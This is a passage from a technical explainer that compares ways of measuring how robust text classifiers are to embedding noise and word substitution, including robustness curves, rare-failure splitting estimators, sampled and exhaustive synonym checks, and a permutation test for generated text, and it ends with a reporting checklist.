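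Dropout's advantage reverses with repeated attempts. After ten tries with the transferred texts, the three randomised models rank in the same order as in the noise test, with dynamic attention first, the combined version second and dropout last. This order holds in four of the five settings, and dynamic attention still comes first in the fifth, prompt-tuned reviews.

This apparent support for the noise test has a simpler explanation. Both tests fail a text after a single wrong answer, so a model whose answers vary from run to run does badly on both, regardless of how well it handles synonyms. The static model can't be used to check this explanation, because the researchers chose the transferred texts because it had misclassified them.

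Many of these tampered texts also seem to lie just across the boundary. Across all three attacks combined, texts that the static model mislabeled with a confidence below 0.65 also fooled the dynamic-attention version 13% of the time and the dropout version 31% of the time. When the confidence was above 0.95, the figures were 43% and 68%. If a text is close to the boundary, a small random change inside the model can restore the right label, or lose it again on the next try. The transfer tests therefore measure stability around the tampered texts, while the noise test measures it around the originals.

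### Points in space that are not sentences

Distance in embedding space is also only a rough guide to meaning. *NLP Verification* uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between regions of the vector space and the sentences they are supposed to represent. Most points in such a region match no sentence, and the region can exclude sentences with the same meaning while including some with a different meaning.

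The study measured this gap with two collections of sentences, one of questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and one of medical queries. A program turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the researchers treated as a point and surrounded with a small region. They then calculated the share of regions where they could prove that the classifier always answers correctly, and how many reworded versions of the sentences fell inside any region.

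| Region around each sentence | Regions proved safe (robot / medical) | Reworded sentences inside (robot / medical) |
|---|---|---|
| Small cube (±0.005 per coordinate) | 88.67% / 97.86% | 1.95% / 0.09% |
| Larger cube (±0.05 per coordinate) | 0.00% / 5.00% | 38.47% / 28.49% |
| Box fitted around examples of rewording | 1.80% / 50.09% | 47.67% / 28.74% |

Proofs succeed for a high percentage of the small cubes, but in the medical collection these cubes contain only 10 of 11,209 reworded sentences, so the proofs are correct but nearly useless. Larger cubes contain many more rewordings, but most proofs about them fail.

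The last row is the most relevant to the noise test because it separates the effect of size from that of shape. On average, the medical boxes have about 200 times the volume of the larger cubes, yet the researchers could prove ten times as many of them safe. The boxes extend in the directions in which rewording moves a sentence, while a cube extends equally in all directions. Some of the test sentences came from the same kinds of rewording, which probably helped the boxes a little. Like the size of a cube, the perturbation strength, μ, sets how far the noise goes without accounting for the directions that rewording takes. The exact percentages don't carry over because they concern whole sentences, not single tokens.

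*The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) makes a more basic objection. It distinguishes continuous robustness, which requires the classifier to give the same answer at every point within a certain distance, from discrete robustness, which requires this only at the points that correspond to real words. Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness, because the real words are among the points. The reverse doesn't hold, because a classifier can handle every real word nearby and still fail at a point between them that no user could type.

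A proof of continuous robustness covers every point in the region, including the few that are words, but 500 random noisy copies almost certainly miss all of those words. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the classifier would keep its prediction if a word were replaced with a nearby synonym. The copy that causes a failure may also lie where there are no words, so failing doesn't show that any synonym would change the prediction.

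La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also point out that "good" and "bad" often have similar embeddings because people use them in similar sentences. A distance of 1.5 may lead to a synonym in one case and in another to a word with the opposite meaning, which ought to change the classifier's answer. The noise is unlikely to cause this problem because it never gets near the other word. But these similar embeddings are another reason not to treat a strength of 1.5 as about as much disturbance as one synonym substitution.

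### Typical disturbance, typos and paraphrases

A defender of the noise test could reply that it isn't meant to predict attacks. Worst-case and typical disturbances differ, and someone who runs a classifier for honest users may care more about typical ones. This is a fair point, and work on image classifiers supports it. Franceschi and colleagues used their theory of random noise to predict how coarsely a computer can round the values in a photograph before a network changes its answer. Most photographs kept their label when the values were rounded to as few as 3 bits, even though the rounding visibly damaged the images.

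Whether random noise is typical depends on the system. Cameras and rounding produce something close to it in images, but nothing a writer does adds Gaussian noise to a token embedding. Some text systems add such noise on purpose to hide what a user typed, as in *Natural Language Understanding with Privacy-Preserving BERT*, and storing embeddings with fewer digits has a somewhat similar effect. For these systems, a robustness curve measures a disturbance that occurs in use, provided the tester matches the type and size of the noise.

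Typos are a poor match for the noise copies. A misspelling such as "iike" adds a token, which shifts every later token by one position. A noise copy always keeps the number and order of tokens, and at the main modification rate 90% of them are unchanged.

Paraphrases are even further away. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska describe a classifier that handles "the movie was good" and close variants such as "the film was nice". We can't infer from this how it will treat "an enjoyable thriller", which has a different length and shares no words with the original. Adding more noise to the original won't produce this paraphrase.

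Some recent research avoids the problem by disturbing the text itself. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) tests language models on 300 Wikipedia passages with six kinds of disturbance, including random characters, slips onto a neighbouring key, random words and synonyms. Strength is the probability of replacing each character, word or token, so a strength of 10% is easy to interpret. Testing each kind separately can also show that a model handles typos well but synonyms badly, which a single curve for embedding noise can't show.

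Research on word substitution still uses attacks to test robustness. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) proposes a new defence and evaluates it with several attack programs, including PWWS and TextFooler. It allows up to eight replacements for each word, all within a Euclidean distance of 0.5. That distance is measured in GloVe, an older set of word embeddings with 300 numbers per word, so it isn't comparable with the distances of 0.9 to 2.2 in BERT. Word substitution is also a finite problem. With eight replacements for each word, changing exactly three words in a 30-word text gives about two million possible versions, all made of real words, whereas the noise test samples 500 points from an infinite number that don't correspond to real words.

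The best recent support for the noise test is indirect. *SALMAN* (2025) gives each text a stability score, based on how much a language model distorts the distances between similar texts. It compares the 1% of texts with the best scores to the 1% with the worst by deleting, inserting and swapping parts of them, and by running more elaborate synonym attacks. These changes had a larger effect on the texts with poor scores. If some texts are generally fragile, random noise might pick out the same ones as an attacker would, even though the noise never reaches the attacker's words. However, the *SALMAN* score doesn't come from random embedding noise, and results from the two extremes are weak evidence about the 98% of texts in between.

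It would be easy to check directly whether the noise test predicts vulnerability to word substitution. The tester would put the same 200 reviews through both the noise test and an attack, using a static classifier to keep chance out of the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 150 reviews pass at a strength of 1.5 and TextFooler fools the classifier on 40% of them, compared with 70% of the 50 that fail. The noise test would then help identify vulnerable reviews, although a pass would be far from a guarantee. If the two rates were about equal, the noise test would be no help in predicting which reviews are vulnerable. Shen and colleagues had the classifier, the attacks and the noise test, but they report only totals for each model, so we can't tell from their results which case is closer to the truth.

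## Other measures, and when to use which

Attacking a classifier is the better way to find out whether attackers can fool it. The noise-copy test is useful for other purposes because it needs only the model's label for each copy. It doesn't need gradients or confidence scores and makes no assumptions about the network's structure, so the same procedure works on a small network, a 24-layer transformer or a randomised model. It also gives a result when a formal proof can guarantee only a radius of almost zero, or none at all.

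A graded result can show changes that a yes-or-no guarantee misses. Webb and colleagues tracked a small image network through 100 rounds of a training method designed to make networks certifiable. They estimated how often random disturbances of three sizes changed the network's predictions on 50 images. The training improved tolerance of medium disturbances (up to 0.2 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1), but tolerance of the largest ones (0.3) began to fall after about 20 rounds. The certification method couldn't show either change because it ran out of memory at both sizes.

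The noise-copy test needs access to the embeddings. A company that can only send text to a rented commercial model can't add the noise, but it can still run tests that use real words.

### How often a fragile text fails

The all-correct rule doesn't measure how badly a text fails. With 500 copies, a text with a failure probability of 1% and a text with one of 40% both fail the rule almost every time, so they count the same.

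Suppose two classifiers are each tested on noisy copies of 200 reviews. Each never fails on 150 of the reviews and sometimes fails on the other 50. On those 50, the first classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong and the second gets 40% wrong. Both classifiers have a statistical robustness of about 75%. But if users send each review once, with noise, the first classifier gets 0.25% of them wrong and the second gets 10%.

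A tester can show this difference by also reporting the average share of wrong copies, which requires running all 500 copies of each text instead of stopping at the first error. But the average shouldn't replace the curve. An average of 10% could come from 20 out of 200 reviews that fail on every copy, which would give a statistical robustness of 90%, or from 200 reviews that each fail on one copy in ten, which would give 0%.

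Wang, Webb and Rainforth, in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, make this average their main measure. In symbols, it is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)/N,

where pᵢ is the failure probability of text *i*. They illustrate the choice with a network that diagnoses disease from medical images. One version resists every disturbance on 80% of the images, but random noise often fools it on the rest. Another gives the right answer for 95% of random disturbances overall, although it is completely safe on far fewer images. If the noise comes from imperfect scanners and not from an attacker, they argue, the second version is better for patients.

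The average also needs far fewer copies per text. Wang and colleagues found that one noisy copy of each text is often enough if there are many texts. A single copy provides almost no information about its own text, but the errors cancel out over a large dataset.

A tester who can run 100,000 classifications could use 500 copies of each of 200 reviews, or one copy of each of 100,000 reviews. For the weaker classifier in the example above, which has an average error of 10%, the first design measures that error to within about 2.4 percentage points and the second to within about 0.2. The second design doesn't work for the all-correct rule, because testing one copy of a text can't show whether the classifier would get all 500 right.

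### Failures too rare to count

Counting wrong copies becomes impractical when the failure probability *p* is very small. With *n* copies, the standard error of the estimate is about √(p/n), or 1/√(np) as a fraction of *p*. Keeping this relative error at 10% takes about 100/p copies, which is 100,000 when *p* is 0.1% and 100 million when *p* is one in a million.

Webb and colleagues developed their method for such cases. They begin with a function, s(**x**), that measures how close an input is to failing. For a classifier, it is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the reference label, so the answer is wrong when s(**x**) is zero or more. (In their image experiments, the reference label is the network's own answer to the undisturbed image. A tester with labelled reviews could use the correct label.) The failure probability is then an integral over all possible disturbed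 inputs:

p = ∫ 1{s(**x**) ≥ 0} f(**x**) d**x**.

Here f(**x**) is the probability density of the disturbed inputs, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The integral is the probability that a disturbed input fails. If f(**x**) describes the noisy copies of a review, this is the same *p* as before.

Adaptive multi-level splitting estimates a small *p* by breaking it into a chain of larger probabilities. For noise copies, it would work like this:

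1. Make, say, 1,000 noise copies and compute *s* for each.
2. Find the value of *s* that the worst 10% of copies reach. This is the first level, L₁.
3. Discard the other 90% and duplicate the remaining copies at random until there are 1,000 again.
4. Give each copy a long series of small random changes to its noise, rejecting any change that takes *s* back below the level. The acceptance rule, known as Metropolis–Hastings, keeps the copies distributed like ordinary noise copies that happen to have reached that level.
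5. Find the next level in the same way, and continue until the level reaches zero.

The failure probability is the product of the shares at each stage:

p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_K₋₁).

The vertical bar means "given that". If six levels each keep 10% of the copies and the classifier gets 30% of the last group wrong, *p* is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million. Calculating *p* this way only requires estimating probabilities of 10% or more.

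If no failure exists, the level never reaches zero, so the procedure would run forever. The researchers therefore stop it when the product falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. In the training experiment, this minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁰⁸.

The first test of the method used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier work had used formal proofs to settle 500 questions about this network, and counterexamples existed for 172 of them. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172. Plain sampling missed the eight rarest, even with ten billion samples per question. Both methods correctly returned zero for the other 328.

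| Network | Plain sampling | Time per estimate | Time with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car collisions, 6 inputs | 10 billion samples | about 3 minutes | about 3 seconds |
| Small image networks (MNIST, CIFAR-10) | 5 billion samples | about 20 minutes | a few minutes |
| Larger image network (CIFAR-100), 2 million parameters | 5 million samples | about 1 hour | 5 to 15 minutes |

The two methods agreed closely when failures were common enough for plain sampling to work. The number of small changes in step 4 mattered more for images with more pixels and for rarer failures. Keeping more than 10% of the copies at each level introduced bias.

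The largest of these networks has less than 1% of the parameters of BERT-large, so the cost for text needs a rough calculation. Suppose the tester uses 300 copies and makes 250 small changes to each copy at every level, which is within the range of settings in the image experiments. Each new level then takes 75,000 classifications. In the ideal case, where the changes make the copies independent of each other, the costs for one text are:

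| Failure probability | Classifications with splitting | Plain sampling, same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 150,000 | 11,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 375,000 | 5.6 million |

Splitting starts to take less compute than plain counting at a failure rate somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The noise-copy test separates passes from fails at a rate of around 1 in 700, so plain counting is the better choice there.

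Splitting needs the classifier's scores as well as its labels, and the same input must always get the same score. A randomised model does not meet this condition unless the tester treats its internal random draws as part of the input.

Webb and colleagues warn that the method may be the wrong choice against a capable attacker. The failures an attacker looks for may have a probability below the chosen minimum, or even exactly zero. Real words, for example, have a probability of exactly zero under Gaussian noise.

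### Random substitutions of real words

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, keep the idea of a failure probability but sample real words. They list up to five synonyms for each word in a text. All the texts that someone could write by swapping up to a set number of words for listed synonyms make up the test region. Their score, PR, is the share of that region that the classifier labels correctly:

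PR = (variants labelled correctly) / (all variants in the region).

A long review has far too many variants to check, so the researchers draw *N* of them at random and use the share of correct answers as an estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, limits how far off the estimate can be:

P(|estimate − PR| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²).

If the tester wants an error below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the right-hand side must be less than δ. Solving for *N* gives

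N > ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so *N* must be at least 18,445. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The researchers used 5,000 variants per text, which gives an error of at most 2.5 points with 99.5% confidence. The formula doesn't depend on the model or the length of the text. It also applies to noisy copies, where 500 copies give a text's failure probability to within about six points.

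Their main experiment used a 12-layer BERT that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. An attack fooled it on 89.9% of 1,000 reviews by changing an average of 4.5 words in reviews that average 215. But for 90.66% of the reviews, the classifier correctly labelled more than 90% of random variants with up to a quarter of the words changed.

Those random variants are heavily altered. If every word in a 215-word review had five synonyms, variants with 53 changed words would outnumber those with 52 by about 15 to 1, so more than nine in ten random variants would have the maximum of 53 changes. Fifty random swaps usually don't change the classifier's answer, but four or five well-chosen ones do. Theory predicts the same difference between random and worst-case disturbance for noise, but here every variant consists of real words.

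Yang and colleagues conclude that well-trained models are usually robust to word substitution when nobody is attacking them. That seems fair for this kind of substitution, but real writers don't choose synonyms at random, and the score depends on the quality of the synonym list.

The 90.66% isn't comparable with statistical robustness, because a review with a PR of 0.91 counts as a success here but would fail the all-correct rule.

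### Guarantees for text

The tester can sometimes check every variant instead of sampling. Yang and colleagues point out that the number of variants is manageable if only a few words may change. They checked every variant for a sample of IMDB reviews with the same BERT classifier.

| Words an attacker may change | Reviews where no listed swap changes the answer | Average time to certify a review |
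|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.34% | 3 seconds |
| up to 2 | 74.09% | 4 minutes |
| up to 3 | 61.52% | 1 hour 47 minutes |

Short texts have far fewer variants to check. A 30-word review with five synonyms per word has 150 variants with one changed word, 10,875 with two and 507,500 with three. Checking all the single-word swaps takes fewer classifications than the 500 noise copies at one strength, and it shows for certain whether any of those swaps changes the prediction. Anyone with a static classifier and short texts should probably run this check before the noise test. The guarantee covers only the synonyms on the list, and it doesn't hold for a randomised model.

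A proof about distances in the embedding space is much harder to get. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tries to find the robustness radius of a text when only the embeddings of chosen words can change.

The safe radius couldn't be computed exactly, so it was bracketed between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit came from enclosing the possible outputs of each layer between straight-line bounds and following these bounds through the network. If the right label still scores highest in the worst case, the whole region is safe. The upper limit came from searching for real replacement words that change the answer, since the safe radius can't be larger than the distance to any such word.

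The two limits are often very far apart. On short film reviews, with a common set of 50-dimensional word embeddings called GloVe, the lower limit averaged 0.7% of the widest distance in the embedding space and the upper limit 64.6%. (The upper figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers entered the full width whenever their search found no damaging word.)

The lower limits also shrink as the embeddings gain dimensions. With simple embeddings trained for the task, the average lower limit on the same reviews fell from 27.8% of the width in 5 dimensions to 0.2% in 100 dimensions. With few dimensions, the researchers could sometimes prove that no replacement for a given word would change the answer, but those embeddings captured little beyond whether a word is positive or negative.

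These networks were all older types, and La Malfa and colleagues left networks with attention for future work. The results are still consistent with Shen and colleagues' complaint about trivial bounds, since BERT-large has 1,024 dimensions. The embedding gap is part of the difficulty.

### Methods for language models

Some recent methods estimate robustness from the model's confidence instead of counting errors. Levy and colleagues use one called RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) in a word-replacement test that resembles the noise-copy test. For each sentence, RoMA records the model's confidence in the runner-up label across up to 1,000 variants. It then checks whether these values follow a bell curve and, if they don't, applies a transformation that may make them fit. The fitted curve gives the probability that the model chooses the runner-up label.

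Fitting a bell curve to the model's confidence in the wrong label can produce an estimate of the failure probability even when no variant fails. Suppose that confidence averages 0.20 across the variants, with a standard deviation of 0.08 (invented figures). With two labels, the model makes a mistake when the confidence passes 0.50, which is 3.75 standard deviations above the average. Under the bell curve, the failure probability is about 1 in 11,000, so 1,000 variants would usually contain no failures.

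The bell curve may fit the middle of the data but not the far end, where the failures are. If a sentence's classification depends on one word, confidence could be high for nearly all variants and very low for the few that replace that word. In the experiment with a 110-million-parameter BERT, the bell curve fitted 81.6% of the 1,821 test sentences for the best saved version of the model and 75.1% for the final version. The robustness scores were 97.18% and 96.60%, respectively.

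Levy and colleagues also compared RoMA with an exact method on six small artificial networks, and the results differed by at most one percentage point. This is good evidence that the sampling works, but failures were common in all six networks, with rates from 10.6% to 95.4%. At those rates, counting errors would have worked about as well. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the exact method didn't finish within 24 hours, so RoMA's estimated failure rates of 1% to 3% couldn't be checked against it.

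Sampling can evidently estimate an average accurately even when the values don't follow a bell curve. When the researchers simulated typing errors by replacing single letters, the confidence values weren't bell-shaped even after the transformation, but they could test every possible replacement. The exact scores were 94.61% and 93.84%, and estimates from a sample of 500 sentences were within 0.2 percentage points of both.

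Models that write free text need a different approach, because there may be no correct label and two runs on the same input usually differ. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test whether a change to the input affects the answers by more than this ordinary variation:

1. Collect several answers to the original input and the same number to the changed input.
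2. Turn each answer into an embedding, and measure how similar the original answers are to each other and how similar they are to the new ones.
3. Compute a distance between these two sets of similarities.
4. Pool all the answers, deal them at random into two new groups, and compute the distance again. Repeat this many times.

The p-value is the share of random shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one, with the original arrangement counted as one of the shuffles. If the changed input had no effect, the answers would be interchangeable, and the real distance would look like any other. The test shuffles the answers rather than the similarities because similarities that share an answer aren't independent.

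In one experiment, the researchers asked each model a healthcare question and then told it to answer in a particular role. GPT-4's answers didn't change detectably for any of the four medical roles, but they did for "comedian" and for "reviewer" at a machine-learning conference. Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model, showed detectable changes for three of the four medical roles and none of the non-medical roles. The full experiment included 72 comparisons, so at the 5% level three or four would look significant by chance if no role had any effect.

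This test detects change but doesn't determine whether the change is harmful. If it detects no change, there may simply have been too few answers. Rauba and colleagues also found that the results depend on the embedding model used to measure similarity, and that changes are harder to detect in long inputs.

For a randomised classifier, the same idea works with labels instead of embeddings. If a model mislabels a review in 2 of 500 runs without noise and in 12 of 500 with noise (invented figures), an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.01. The noise has probably made that review harder for the model. The all-correct rule would miss this change, because the review fails both with and without noise.

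*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* tests models such as CLIP, which can classify an image by finding the caption, such as "a photo of a dog", whose embedding is nearest to the image's. The researchers add Gaussian noise to the finished caption embeddings and measure the share of images that keep the same nearest caption, averaged over 100 draws of the noise. This takes very little computing time because the network doesn't have to run again after the noise is added.

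In these models, the embeddings of images and captions form two separate clusters. Moving the clusters closer together made the answers more stable under noise without reducing accuracy. Unlike Gaussian noise, the shifts caused by rewording the text had a non-zero average and lay mostly in the directions in which texts already differ. Moving the clusters closer together still improved accuracy on the reworded text, so an improvement found with random noise can carry over to real changes in wording, at least in this kind of model.

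### Choosing a measure

| What the tester wants to know | Suitable measure | Main requirement or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Which model tolerates embedding noise best | Robustness curve | Access to the embeddings |
| How often random noise causes an error | Average share of wrong copies | Many texts, but few copies of each |
| How likely a very rare failure is for one text | Multi-level splitting | Confidence scores from a static model |
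| How often random synonym swaps cause an error | PR, as in Yang and colleagues | A good synonym list and thousands of variants per text |
| Whether any single-word swap changes the answer | A check of every variant | A static model and a fixed synonym list |
| Whether an attacker can find a damaging change | Several word-substitution attacks | A failed attack doesn't prove safety |
| Whether a whole region of the embedding space is safe | Lower limit on the safe radius | Often close to zero |
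| Whether a changed input affects generated text | Permutation test, as in Rauba and colleagues | Repeated runs for each input |

These measures also work well together. For a short-text classifier that the public will use, a sensible minimum would be to check all single-word swaps and run at least one attack. The noise-copy curve is worth adding when comparing versions of one model, especially if some are randomised.

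### What a noise-copy report must state

To let others repeat the test exactly, a full report would give:

- the model, how it was adapted to the task, its embedding size and its clean accuracy on the test texts
- the number of texts, their source and their lengths, and whether texts that the model mislabels without noise stay in
- the perturbation strengths, and the attacks, number of word pairs and percentiles behind the range
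- the formula for the noise scale, the exact point where the noise goes in, and the average noise length measured there
- the modification rate, how the software rounds the number of tokens, and whether markers and padding can receive noise
- the number of copies, and whether each copy gets a new choice of tokens
- the rule for passing, and whether it compares answers with the correct label or with the model's original answer
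- for a randomised model, whether its internal state changes with every copy, and its score at zero noise
- the percentage and confidence interval at every strength, with a paired test for any comparison between models
- the code and random seeds, and whether different strengths and models share the same noise.
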